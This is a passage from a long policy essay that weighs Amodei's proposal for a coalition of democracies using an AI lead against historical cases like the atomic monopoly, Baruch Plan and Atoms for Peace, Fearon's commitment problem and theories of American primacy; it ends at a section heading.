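Amodei raises these doubts about deterrence to explain why an autocracy's lead would be so dangerous, but they apply equally to a lead held by democracies. If nuclear deterrence survives powerful AI, China couldn't use a one-year lead to conquer the United States, and the United States couldn't use one to force China to stop competing. If deterrence fails, a lead could be decisive for either side, and the side that was behind would have a strong reason to act before it was too late.

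Amodei's appeal to caution is a better argument for preventing a Chinese lead than for relying on an American one. Even a 10 percent chance that China could use a lead to dominate the world would justify considerable effort to prevent that lead, but the same chance for democracies would be a poor basis for a strategy. In a footnote, he recommends that nuclear-armed democracies make their deterrents more secure. That seems sensible whoever is ahead, though if China did it too, the coalition's military superiority would be less of a threat.

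### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb from July 1945, when it first tested one, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Its lead in those four years was much clearer than anyone's lead in AI today, yet it could not dictate terms to Moscow.

In 1946 the Soviet government rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. It kept tightening its hold on Eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and blockaded West Berlin that June. The Americans moved bombers of the type that had attacked Hiroshima to Britain, but the blockade lasted another ten months, and they beat it by flying in food and coal. The American nuclear monopoly may have had some influence. Soviet troops left northern Iran in 1946 under American pressure, for instance,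 though historians disagree about whether the bomb contributed.

The United States was in a weak position partly because it had very few bombs, about ten in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's summary, one reader suggests that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities immediately and quickly building more bombs. Another doubts it, because the Soviet Union had recently survived losing a huge part of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

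Washington was also unwilling to use its nuclear monopoly to coerce other countries, so the monopoly did little to make them obey. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and a few others wanted it to force a settlement, but most Americans had just finished one world war and didn't want another. A third reader, drawing on Bostrom's point about people's aversion to risk, says that America would probably have turned down a gamble with an even chance of global hegemony or destruction.

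Amodei could fairly reply that AI is different. Atomic bombs didn't help to design better atomic bombs, so there was no feedback loop to extend the American lead. The bomb was also too destructive to use in a dispute over Czechoslovakia, while a coalition could use its lead in AI every day, without killing anyone, in espionage, persuasion, trade negotiations and other government business.

In other ways, though, America was better placed in 1945 than the entente would be. It alone had the bomb, while today's American AI companies are only some months ahead of Chinese ones. It also had by far the world's largest industrial economy, and its main rival had lost more than 20 million people in the war. Even so, spies helped the Soviet Union get the bomb sooner. A trained AI model is a computer file, so it is easier to steal than the factories needed to make a bomb. One historical case isn't enough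 to predict how AI will turn out, but it shows that even an overwhelming technological lead can produce disappointing results in negotiations.

### Limited wars

Even a country with overwhelming superiority rarely uses all of its strength. Most wars are limited, meaning each side spends only part of its resources on a particular political aim. The American economy is more than a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's, and the United States spent about $2.3 trillion on the war there, but in 2021 it withdrew and the Taliban returned to power. The United States had better weapons throughout, but the Taliban cared more about the outcome and could wait.

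Technology would probably matter more in an all-out war between the United States and China than in a smaller conflict. In a blockade or a fight over an island, for example, better AI would be one factor alongside geography, allies and how much each side was prepared to lose. But the coalition's first aim should be to avoid an all-out war, so it makes little sense to design a strategy around winning one.

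Very good AI might weaken this objection by reducing the casualties a country suffers when it wages war. A government that can send drones instead of soldiers doesn't have to justify soldiers' deaths to its voters, and the people whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed worry about "riskless warfare" for this reason. AI could also help control a hostile population, which America failed to do in Afghanistan. The most effective way to do that would probably be to watch everyone all the time. An autocracy could therefore use a lead of the same size to dominate more thoroughly than a coalition that respected the taboo Amodei wants on such surveillance.

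The United States won the Cold War without ever having a decisive strategic advantage over the Soviet Union. Its economy kept pulling further ahead, so it could pay for weapons, proxy wars and support for its allies more easily than Moscow could. AI could give democracies a similar economic advantage, but building that advantage would take much longer than a year, and they would have to adopt AI across their economies faster than China does.

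## The offer to other states and why they might refuse it

A lead too small to win a war could still be worth having if it persuaded other governments to cooperate. Amodei hopes the benefits of AI will win over most countries, and eventually even the coalition's adversaries. Whether they accept the offer will depend on how much the coalition asks them to give up and whether they trust it to keep its side of the deal.

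### The terms

The benefits could be very large. Amodei suggests in the 2024 essay that within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI, people in poor countries could be healthier than people in rich ones are today. He also describes a "dream scenario" in which poor countries' economies grow by 20 percent a year, which would make them about six times as large after ten years. Half of that growth would come from AI's advice on economic policy and half from the spread of new technology. Few governments could easily explain to their citizens why they had refused such benefits.

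The coalition couldn't hold all of this back. Amodei expects some of the technology to "permeate the world naturally", the way mobile phones spread through sub-Saharan Africa without help from charities. Chemists outside the coalition could copy a new drug, and traders could import better batteries. The coalition could most easily refuse access to the newest chips and the best models, which run on its members' own computers.

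In return, Amodei's 2024 proposal was that most countries support the promotion of democracy and that adversaries give up competing. In June 2026 he added a requirement for safeguards against repression, similar to those he proposes for the United States. Courts or some other legal authority could switch off autonomous weapons, governments couldn't use such weapons on their own people, and anyone facing legal action by the state would have access to AI as good as the state's. He would also stop officials from buying citizens' personal data in bulk, which he says American law still allows, so the United States, the coalition's leading member, would not currently meet all the conditions for joining.

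Amodei doesn't say who would enforce the terms. Presumably the coalition would decide for itself whether a country had kept them, and cut off its access if it hadn't. A country that thought the decision unfair would have nobody to appeal to.

### Changing a government's conduct or changing the government

A ruler can stop threatening his neighbours and stay in power. If he allows a free press and fair elections, he may lose office, and in some countries he would then go to prison. An offer that would persuade him to improve his conduct may therefore be far too small to make him accept a change of regime.

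Amodei's 2024 wording doesn't make clear which of these he wants. "Give up competing" sounds like a demand about conduct, but he also offers adversaries the same bargain as everyone else. Read literally, that bargain would require the Chinese Communist Party to support a campaign against its own system.

In *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, the political analyst Anders Corr (2025) tries to separate the two demands. Corr imagines the coalition offering China AI's civilian benefits if Beijing stops its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, and Chinese citizens would learn about democracy and win reforms themselves. Corr thinks this could democratise China peacefully, provided democracies have a monopoly on the most powerful AI and it proves as valuable as its most optimistic supporters expect.

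Beijing could meet Corr's first demand without changing its political system. But he has published the rest of the plan. A Chinese leader who read it would see that accepting the benefits was meant to lead to the end of one-party rule, and would have good reason to refuse them. Corr also suggests that Beijing might choose to lift its censorship in return for these enormous benefits, but he doesn't explain why its leaders would value them more than their own power.

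Amodei has made the two demands harder to separate. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* points out that he wants new legal limits on AI surveillance at home but considers the same tools legitimate for weakening autocratic adversaries. Even the milder terms of his June essay would threaten a ruler who depends on surveillance to stay in office.

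### The commitment problem

Even if the coalition sincerely asked only for better conduct, an adversary might refuse because it couldn't be sure what the coalition would ask for later. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains why this worry can be rational even when neither side misunderstands the other.

War destroys lives and wealth, so there is normally some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon gives two main reasons why they may fail to reach it. The first is that governments know things about their own strength and resolve that others don't, and have an incentive to bluff. The second is the commitment problem: a government can't easily make a credible promise if it will later be strong enough to break it.

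In a simple version of his model, with invented numbers, countries A and B dispute something worth 1 unit a year. B values each year 10 percent less than the one before, so having the whole thing forever is worth 10 units to it. B would lose 1 unit by fighting a war, and the winner would keep the whole thing. Today each has an even chance of winning, but from next year A's chance will be 80 percent.

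- If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 units.
- If B waits, the most A can give it this year is everything, worth 1 unit. From next year, A only has to leave B as much as it could get by fighting then, which is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 unit, or 0.9 in today's terms. B's total is 1.9 units.

B does better by fighting, even though splitting the prize equally forever would give it 5 units and spare both countries a war. A would gladly promise an equal split today. Next year it would have no reason to keep the promise, and B knows this. Fearon's general condition for B to attack is:

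δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, c is the damage war would do to B, and δ is how much B values next year compared with this year (0.9 in the example). B attacks if its power is about to fall a lot compared with that damage.

Fearon stresses that B fears "the peace it will have to accept" once A is stronger, and not necessarily an invasion. Chinese leaders could likewise refuse to give up competing even if they believed that democracies would never attack them. Any coalition strong enough to impose the bargain could also break it. Once China had fallen far behind, the coalition could demand concessions on trade or Taiwan, or reopen the question of democracy, and China would have little power to say no.

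Giving up powerful AI would itself make China weaker, and Fearon treats concessions that weaken the side making them as a related problem. In 1939 Stalin wanted Finland to give up some small islands that he thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Finland lost about a tenth of its territory but kept its independence. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had let Stalin station troops on their land, and he annexed all three in 1940. If powerful AI matters as much as Amodei thinks, giving it up would be a much larger concession than a few islands.

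Beijing also has reasons for distrust from recent history. Libya agreed in December 2003 to abandon its nuclear weapons programme in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, who was killed. The United States signed a nuclear agreement with Iran in 2015 and left it in 2018 under a new president. Democracies change governments often, and a president can't bind a successor without a treaty, and sometimes can't even with one.

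Fearon's country A takes everything it can get, but real governments often take less. After 1945, the United States helped West Germany and Japan recover when it could have kept them poor. A coalition might also find it hard to break a promise if all its members had to agree to do so. But Germany and Japan had surrendered and had no choice about trusting America, whereas China can choose whether to trust it.

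Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power are the common mechanism behind several problems of this kind. Amodei forecasts such a shift. A post on the LessWrong forum, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state builds superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. The same distrust could lead a state to refuse the coalition's offer, which would be a milder result than war.

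### How the coalition could make its promise credible

Fearon suggests that a rising state can sometimes avoid being attacked by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers used to do something similar when a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. The coalition could do the same with AI, but this would somewhat weaken its own strategy.

The coalition could hand over benefits early, before asking for much in return. It couldn't easily take back a published vaccine formula or a drug factory it had helped build. But it would need to have the benefits ready, and it would lose leverage as it gave them away. Vaccines also wouldn't reassure a government that was worried about its power. To do that, the coalition would have to share chips or the models, which Amodei wants to keep from adversaries. In an interview, ChinaTalk asked him how export controls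 fit with his belief that AI will help humanity broadly.

Shared institutions would give the countries that accept the bargain a say in its terms, which might include a vote on who gets access and at what price. America and its companies would have to accept being outvoted, and neither has shown much sign of wanting that. The votes would also mean little if all the computers were in America, because it could leave the institutions and keep the computers. Hosting some of the computers would give other countries a better guarantee, but those countries could then seize them.

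The coalition could also accept limits on its own military AI and let others check its compliance. Foreign inspectors would need access to some of America's most secret datacentres, and the coalition would have to give up some of the superiority meant to make its adversaries accept the offer.

Smaller steps might help with these problems. In a footnote, Fearon says that concessions should lead to war only if even the smallest possible one would cause a large jump in a state's chances of winning a war. The coalition could therefore trade a year of access for a year of restraint, and renew the deal if both sides had kept it. Neither would lose much if the other cheated, unless AI were improving so fast that a single year mattered enormously. Amodei's later proposal to slow down would therefore make the bargain easier to trust.

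### The Baruch Plan

America has made an offer of this kind before, from a stronger position. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority take control of all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect every country for secret work. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. America would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system was working.

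Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy atomic weapons first and discuss controls afterwards. The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it couldn't take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb less than three years later.

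The two governments disagreed about who should trust the other first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its research while America still had the bomb. Under Gromyko's, America would have disarmed without knowing whether the Soviets were secretly building one. Stalin probably would have refused better terms too. In August 1945 he had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he didn't want foreigners inspecting his country.

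Amodei's bargain gives adversaries less security than Baruch's did. Under Baruch's plan, America promised to eventually give up its bombs, while the coalition would keep its superiority for as long as it could. But besides safety, the coalition could offer cures and economic growth, and Baruch had much less of these to offer.

### Atoms for Peace

Amodei prefers to compare his offer to Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced at the United Nations on 8 December 1953. Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear materials and knowledge for medicine, farming and electricity. Congress changed the law in 1954 to allow more sharing, and America then helped dozens of countries with training and research reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which now inspects nuclear sites around the world, began work in 1957.

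The offer was popular partly because America asked for little. Countries had to promise to use the technology peacefully, and later many had to accept inspections, but they didn't have to promote democracy. Franco's Spain and the Shah's Iran took part. If this is Amodei's model, it supports basing the offer on how countries behave rather than how they choose their governments.

India's first nuclear test shows how an offer to share technology can go wrong. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with the CIRUS research reactor, and America supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but the International Atomic Energy Agency didn't yet exist and nobody had a right to inspect the reactor. India used plutonium from it in the nuclear explosion it set off on 18 May 1974, which it described as peaceful. Canada then ended its nuclear help, and the main exporting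 countries began to agree on stricter rules. India was a democracy when it accepted the reactor and broadly a democracy at the time of the test, so sharing only with democracies wouldn't have prevented the problem.

AI could be easier to share safely than nuclear reactors. If a company runs its model on its own computers and lets foreigners use it over the internet, it can look for misuse and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. Canada could not remotely shut down CIRUS, the reactor it supplied to India. But the possibility of being cut off would make other governments nervous about depending on the model for their hospitals or power grids. Giving them their own copies would remove that risk, but the coalition would have much less control over what they did with them.

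In his notes on Amodei's essay, the British commentator Richard D. North (2025) wonders whether Atoms for Peace was "a damp squib" and says the nuclear stand-off continued despite it. He is right that it continued, and the Soviet Union helped to found the agency while building thousands of weapons. But the agency's inspections have been useful, so "a damp squib" is a bit harsh. Sharing the technology brought many countries into a system of rules without persuading the main adversary to stop competing.

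### Whether AI would help citizens against their rulers

Amodei also hopes that autocracies might change without their rulers' consent. In the 2024 essay he imagines giving everyone an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. Repressive governments survive partly because people don't know how many others share their discontent. An AI that dictators couldn't block might help people find this out and organise.

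This works only if authoritarian governments can't block the West's AI. North points out that they control the airwaves and people's phones, and he sees no obvious way for the AI to get past those controls. Satellite internet avoids a country's cables, but it needs equipment that police can jam or confiscate. Amodei thinks superior AI may be able to create channels that autocracies can't block or monitor, but he doesn't describe how they would work.

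People also have to want the information. Chen and Yang, in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), gave university students in Beijing free tools to get around censorship. Access alone had almost no effect on how much politically sensitive news they read. When the researchers also encouraged some students to read foreign news for a while, many kept reading it afterwards and became more critical of the government. This is mixed evidence for Amodei. An AI that everyone used for homework and health advice might make people more curious than a foreign newspaper does, but unblocking information wouldn't be enough by itself.

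Governments can also use AI to control their own people. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, compared records of protests in China with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition technology. Officials bought more of it after unrest, and the purchases helped to reduce later protests. Anthropic describes a harsher case in Xinjiang, where the security services have combined facial recognition, biometric records and communications monitoring to control ethnic minorities. It says China has also exported such technology to other autocracies.

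Chinese chatbots are another obstacle, because most Chinese citizens are more likely to use one of them than a smuggled American model. Knight (2025), in *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration*, notes that Chinese rules require chatbots to support the Communist Party's account of events. Asked about the disappearance of the tennis player Peng Shuai, DeepSeek's R1 model replied that the government acts in the people's best interests. The American company Perplexity tried to remove this bias from a copy of the model, but Knight says it is hard to remove, probably because censors had already filtered much of the Chinese text used in training.

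The evidence so far suggests that AI helps the police more than protesters, at least where the police control the network. But none of this evidence involves powerful AI, which might change the balance. Economic growth might also help. North fairly warns that several of the East Asian economies Amodei admires grew rich under authoritarian governments, though South Korea and Taiwan became democracies after decades of growth. If Corr is right about the long run, Beijing would have even more reason to keep foreign AI out.

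### Chinese responses and the rival offer

Chinese leaders don't seem to have replied to the 2024 bargain. The *Global Times* would probably dismiss it as a way to protect an American monopoly, as it did Amodei's call for a slowdown. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst whom Anthropic quotes was alarmed by Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. He wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Anthropic uses the remark as evidence of an American lead, but it also shows that an American model released for defensive work can look like a threat to people in China.

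Some Chinese people who might be sympathetic have objected too. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its services to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based, and called China an adversarial nation. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind that month, wrote that such statements were a large part of why he left, though he doubted that most people at the company agreed with them. Amodei and Anthropic say their quarrel is with the Chinese government and not the Chinese people, but that distinction is hard to maintain when the restrictions apply to both.

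China has its own offer. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, with help for developing countries, and warned against letting the technology become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Chinese companies already give away many of their models. Knight compares this with the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment, which is in more than 70 percent of 4G networks in sub-Saharan Africa. A government that can download a fairly good Chinese model for free has less reason to accept the coalition's conditions for a better one, especially if it doesn't need the best.

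Other countries also may not see the coalition as Amodei does. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, calls his picture of good democracies facing bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic" and complains that Donald Trump controls the military power Amodei would strengthen. Large democracies such as India, Brazil and South Africa trade with both sides and may prefer not to choose. Even close allies have had doubts. Knight, who advised the US government's AI Safety Institute, notes that Vice President Vance said "America" 20 times and "collaboration" once in his February 2025 speech at the AI summit in Paris. The US delegation then refused to sign the summit's joint statement.

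### Who has received the benefits so far

The release of Mythos Preview shows how valuable access to a restricted model can be. Anthropic says the model helped the makers of the Firefox web browser fix more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Countries whose companies can't use such a model will have weaker defences than others. Anthropic chose the first partners itself, and most of the best-known ones were American technology companies. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model, but testing it is different from using it to protect the country's banks and hospitals.

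Allies may have enough leverage to bargain for access to AI instead of relying on generosity. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* advises European leaders to trade on the parts of the AI supply chain they already control, such as the Dutch machines that chipmakers need, to get the models they want, rather than try to build every part themselves. This would make the coalition's inner circle more equal than the 2024 essay suggests, because the countries that could do most to disrupt the export controls would also get the best terms. Poor countries that control nothing the coalition needs would gain less from this bargaining.

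The Gulf monarchies have secured access to advanced American AI chips without becoming democracies. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a group of datacentres in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use five gigawatts of power, as much as several large nuclear reactors produce. In November the United States allowed state-backed companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. It mainly wanted guarantees that the chips wouldn't reach China. G42, the Emirati company involved, had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. This is good evidence that offering access to AI can change how a recipient behaves, but there is no comparable example of a country changing its system of government to get that access.

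Amodei dislikes part of this arrangement, and warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* that undemocratic governments could seize the datacentres on their territory and use the AI for their own purposes. But he has been more willing to take the Gulf's money. In a message to Anthropic's staff that WIRED published in July 2025, he wrote that the company would seek investment from the Emirates and Qatar, although it would probably enrich "dictators". He said he wasn't thrilled about this, but the region had easily $100 billion or more to invest, and staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He thought that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

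Amodei still opposed building large datacentres for training AI in the Gulf, but he thought Anthropic could take money from the region without giving the investors control. The distinction is reasonable, though he admitted that investors can gain influence because a company hopes they will invest again. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund put money into Anthropic that September, and MGX, a fund backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, helped lead a $30 billion investment in February 2026. Neither government had to promise political reform in return.

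## Older arguments for American primacy

Since 1945 several writers, most of them American, have argued that democracies should use a period of great strength to shape the world while that strength lasts. Many of them favoured primacy, a policy of keeping one state, or its alliance, far stronger than any rival. Their critics expect weaker states to respond by balancing, that is, by arming or forming alliances to offset the dominant power. The entente doesn't exist yet, so the American experience since 1991 is the best evidence on who is right.

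### Resemblance and influence

There is little evidence that Amodei drew on the theorists of primacy. In his three paragraphs from 2024, he mentions Fukuyama, Atoms for Peace and the missing RAND paper, but none of these theorists. Richard Fontaine, who commented on drafts of the June 2026 essay, once advised Senator John McCain. McCain proposed a "League of Democracies" during his 2008 presidential campaign, but this personal connection doesn't show where Amodei got the idea of a coalition in 2024.

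Tegmark writes in *The Hopium Wars* that some people privately call the entente strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". If so, they see it as primacy under a gentler name. But most of its resemblances to older proposals could have arisen independently, since people who face similar problems often reach similar answers.

### Russell and the atomic bomb

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed something close to the entente twelve days after the bombing of Hiroshima. Writing in the newspaper *Forward* on 18 August 1945, he said the Americans could use their "position of temporary superiority" to disarm every country that would not enter a close military alliance with the United States and share its military secrets. He thought this might take one or two short wars and would lead to a new League of Nations under American leadership, but he feared that respect for international justice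 would keep Washington from trying it.

In December 1947 Bertrand Russell told the Royal Empire Society in London that the West should build an alliance strong enough to give the Soviet Union a choice between joining and war. He thought Moscow would probably join. He later denied having favoured such threats, but in 1959 he admitted to a BBC interviewer that he had, and said he didn't regret it.

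Like Russell, Amodei relies on a temporary lead, makes the adversary an open offer and hopes it will accept without a fight. He offers much more than Russell, who could promise the Soviets little besides safety. He drops Russell's ultimatum, which is a great moral improvement, but he also drops the world government, which was Russell's answer to what would happen when the American lead ended. By then a single authority would have controlled all the bombs, so nobody could have caught up. Amodei's coalition leaves its members and its adversaries as separate states, and he has no equivalent answer.

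Washington never made the threat Russell proposed, and Soviet conduct during the atomic monopoly gives little reason to think it would have worked.

### Krauthammer and the 1992 guidance

In *The Unipolar Moment*, the columnist Krauthammer (1990) argued that the United States was the only first-rate power at the end of the Cold War. Many people at the time expected power to spread to Japan, Germany and other new centres, but he argued that no other country had the military, diplomatic, political and economic means to be decisive in any conflict it chose to enter. He listed Germany, Japan, Britain, France and the declining Soviet Union as second-rank powers, and left China out.

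He expected multipolarity, in which several powers are roughly equal, to come "in time", perhaps in another generation. American primacy could end in one decade instead of three or four if America ruined its own economy, but he denied that foreign commitments would ruin it. Defence took 5.4 percent of national output in 1990, compared with almost twice that share under President Kennedy.

Krauthammer wanted to use American strength against what he called Weapon States, small and aggressive countries with weapons of mass destruction. Iraq was his main example. He proposed denying them advanced technology, disarming those that got the weapons anyway, and building missile defences in case both failed. To deny them technology, he wanted a successor to COCOM, the committee through which Western countries had limited technology sales to the Soviet bloc. Amodei likewise wants to limit technology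 sales to China, which is far larger than the Weapon States and makes many of the goods the coalition's members buy.

The threat turned out smaller than Krauthammer expected. He quoted a forecast by Dick Cheney, then secretary of defence, that by 2000 thirty countries would have chemical weapons and ten would be able to use biological ones. Krauthammer thought it certain that the number of states with such weapons and the missiles to carry them would rise dramatically. Since then, only Pakistan and North Korea have joined the states that have tested nuclear weapons, and South Africa has dismantled the six it had built. Export controls and American pressure deserve some of the credit. But in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons Iraq no longer had. The entente would also have to act on estimates of what a secretive adversary could soon do, and it could make the same kind of mistake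 with a much stronger country.

Krauthammer thought a true coalition needed partners of comparable strength. He called the alliance against Iraq "pseudo-multilateralism", because America acted essentially alone and recruited "a ship here, a brigade there" for appearances. The entente would be somewhat closer to a true coalition, because it can't make the best chips without Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. But nearly all its frontier models would come from American companies.

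Policymakers in Washington were less confident than Krauthammer. Fareed Zakaria recalls that they assumed the end of unipolarity was close and welcomed it, and that Krauthammer himself predicted in a newspaper column that Germany and Japan would soon follow independent foreign policies.

Some Pentagon officials wanted the United States to remain the only superpower. In February 1992, staff working for Paul Wolfowitz, the department's policy chief, drafted a Defense Planning Guidance, an internal document that sets out what the armed forces should prepare for. Its first objective was to prevent the emergence of a new rival on the scale of the Soviet Union. The United States would try to persuade potential competitors that "they need not aspire to a greater role" to protect their legitimate interests. *The New York Times* published the leaked draft in March, and after an outcry the Pentagon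 rewrote it in milder terms.

Amodei's hope that adversaries will "give up competing" is very close to what the drafters wanted in 1992. They relied on a similar mix of strength and reassurance, but they also worried about allies and wanted to discourage advanced industrial nations from challenging American leadership. Amodei shows no such worry and wants the other democracies to become stronger. He also asks more of rivals than the drafters did, because under their approach a potential rival could accept American leadership without supporting a campaign for democracy.

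### Whether a wide margin deters rivals

The political scientist William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that unipolarity would be both lasting and peaceful. Great powers often fight over who should lead, or because they misjudge each other's strength. He thought that if one state was far enough ahead, no other state would seriously dispute its leadership, and such misjudgments would be less likely.

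His argument requires the leader to be stronger than every plausible alliance against it, not just the second-strongest state. Suppose the leader has 100 units of power and the next three states have 40, 30 and 20. Together they have only 90, so each does better by staying on good terms with the leader. If the strongest of the three grows to 60, they have 110 together, and an alliance against the leader begins to make sense.

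Wohlforth believed the United States was past this threshold, for two reasons. It led in military, economic and technological power at once, which no earlier leading state had done. It was also an ocean away from the other great powers, whose neighbours would fear them more than they feared the United States. If Washington acted skilfully, he thought unipolarity might last as long as the Cold War's two-sided balance had.

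Kenneth Waltz, the best-known theorist of balancing, disagreed. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he called unipolarity the least durable arrangement of power. He argued that dominant states weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad. Even if they behave with restraint, other states worry about how they will behave later and work to restore a balance. Waltz admitted that his theory couldn't predict when this would happen. In *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993), Christopher Layne had predicted that new great powers would end American dominance between 2000 and 2010, as rivals had earlier risen against France and Britain.

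These theorists had very few precedents to draw on. *American Ascendancy-And the Pretense of Concert*, in The National Interest, identifies the closest one as Rome at its height, almost two thousand years earlier. Experts also disagreed about whether unipolarity still existed. Samuel Huntington of Harvard argued in 1999, the year of Wohlforth's article, that it had already ended without Washington noticing, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Superpower's Hubris*. In *The Unipolar Moment Revisited*, Krauthammer (2002) concluded instead that the unipolar moment he had described had become an era.

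Both sides turned out partly right. No alliance of great powers formed against the United States in the 1990s, and Germany and Japan remained its allies, so Wohlforth's predictions held up better than his critics' for the first decade or two. But China's economy grew from about a ninth the size of America's in 1999, at market exchange rates, to about three quarters by 2021, though the ratio has since fallen. China has also built the world's largest navy by number of ships and drawn close to Russia. Theorists still haven't settled the question, and in 2023 Wohlforth and his colleague Stephen Brooks still argued that the world was partly unipolar.

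Layne expected a challenger about ten years too early, a modest error for this kind of forecast. More important for the entente strategy, China rose mainly by trading with the United States and its allies, a route that Amodei's export controls would partly close. But China already has a large industrial base, and the controls give it more reason to balance against the United States than it had when America was buying its goods and encouraging it to join the World Trade Organization.

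An AI lead also fits Wohlforth's conditions badly. The margin he described covered every important kind of power, while China is ahead of the United States in manufacturing and electricity. Amodei's June 2026 essay contains a possible reply. He expects AI to become "the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation", in which case a lead in AI would bring a lead in the other kinds of power. He says a nation even three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, which would be far past Wohlforth's threshold. But he is guessing about a three-year gap, and the democracies are some months ahead.

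### Wars and costs under unipolarity

Nuno Monteiro argued that even a stable unipolar world would not be peaceful. In *Unrest Assured* (2011) he pointed out that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. Wohlforth had explained why great powers wouldn't fight one another, but America fought most of these wars against much weaker states.

Monteiro thinks unipolarity helps cause such wars. During the Cold War, a small state threatened by one superpower could turn to the other. Under unipolarity it has no protector and can't be sure the dominant power will leave it alone, so it has good reason to seek nuclear weapons. The dominant power is then tempted to attack before it gets them. America invaded Iraq, which had no bomb, while North Korea built one and has so far escaped attack.

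This theory is awkward for the entente strategy, because Amodei wants to isolate the coalition's worst adversaries. An isolated government might accept the bargain, as he hopes, but it might also look for a cheap way to deter an attack, such as biological weapons, which powerful AI could make easier to build. The danger would be greatest if the coalition had made clear that it wanted to weaken autocracies from within.

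In his later book, *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), Monteiro was more hopeful about large states. He argued that they needn't balance militarily against the dominant power if they have nuclear weapons and it doesn't obstruct their economic growth. Washington followed roughly this policy towards China for about two decades, which kept the peace but also allowed China to become a serious competitor. The entente strategy instead accepts more hostility now to avoid facing a stronger rival later.

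Barry Posen argues against American primacy in *Restraint* (2014). He thinks that trying to spread democracy and guarantee allies' security all over the world makes enemies and encourages allies to spend too little on their own armies or take risks they would otherwise avoid. He argues that the United States should keep control of the seas, air and space, stop any one state from dominating Europe and Asia, and leave the rest to others. Brown University's Costs of War project estimated the cost of America's wars after September 2001 at about $8 trillion, including future care for veterans. Much of it paid for attempts to remake governments in Afghanistan and Iraq.

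Posen's argument is compatible with parts of Amodei's plan. Someone who wants to prevent China from dominating Asia could support export controls on chips and better protection for nuclear submarines. They would probably oppose mutual defence with a coalition that ideally covers the whole world, and would certainly oppose making support for democracy a condition of access to medicine or chips.

The American record on peace is mixed. The great powers have not fought each other directly since 1991, though nuclear weapons and trade may explain this better than unipolarity does. Kupchan, in *Between Two Orders*, thinks the old order is "expiring" with nothing to replace it. The symptoms he lists include the rivalry between the United States and China, Russia's war in Ukraine, and an American and Israeli attack on Iran that grew into a regional war. America started one of these conflicts, so its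 declining dominance can't fully explain them.

### Lasting by accepting limits

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry starts from a problem much like Amodei's. A country that wins a major war suddenly gains a power advantage over other countries, and knows that the advantage will shrink. It can dominate them, withdraw, or use its power to build an order they will accept. Ikenberry thinks building such an order is the best way to turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one.

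Weaker states will accept the order only if the leader limits what it can do to them. Ikenberry describes three ways of doing so. The leader can make its decisions openly so that other governments can anticipate them, join institutions that are hard to leave, and give weaker members a real say. In return, the weaker states follow the rules, even when the leader is no longer strong enough to make them. Democracies are better at limiting themselves than autocracies because their politics are public and they can't easily reverse course in secret.

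His strongest example is the order America and its allies built after 1945. America kept some privileges, such as enough votes in the International Monetary Fund to block major decisions. But it stationed troops in Europe, which made abandoning its allies harder, and it consulted them constantly. NATO has grown from 16 members at the end of the Cold War to 32 now. When America invaded Iraq in 2003 without the approval of the UN Security Council, France and Germany opposed it loudly, but they didn't leave the alliance or arm against Washington.

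The episode also shows that institutions didn't stop the United States when it really wanted something. The weaker states stayed partly because they still needed American protection. The limits Ikenberry describes seem able to reassure allies without giving them much control.

### Clubs of democracies

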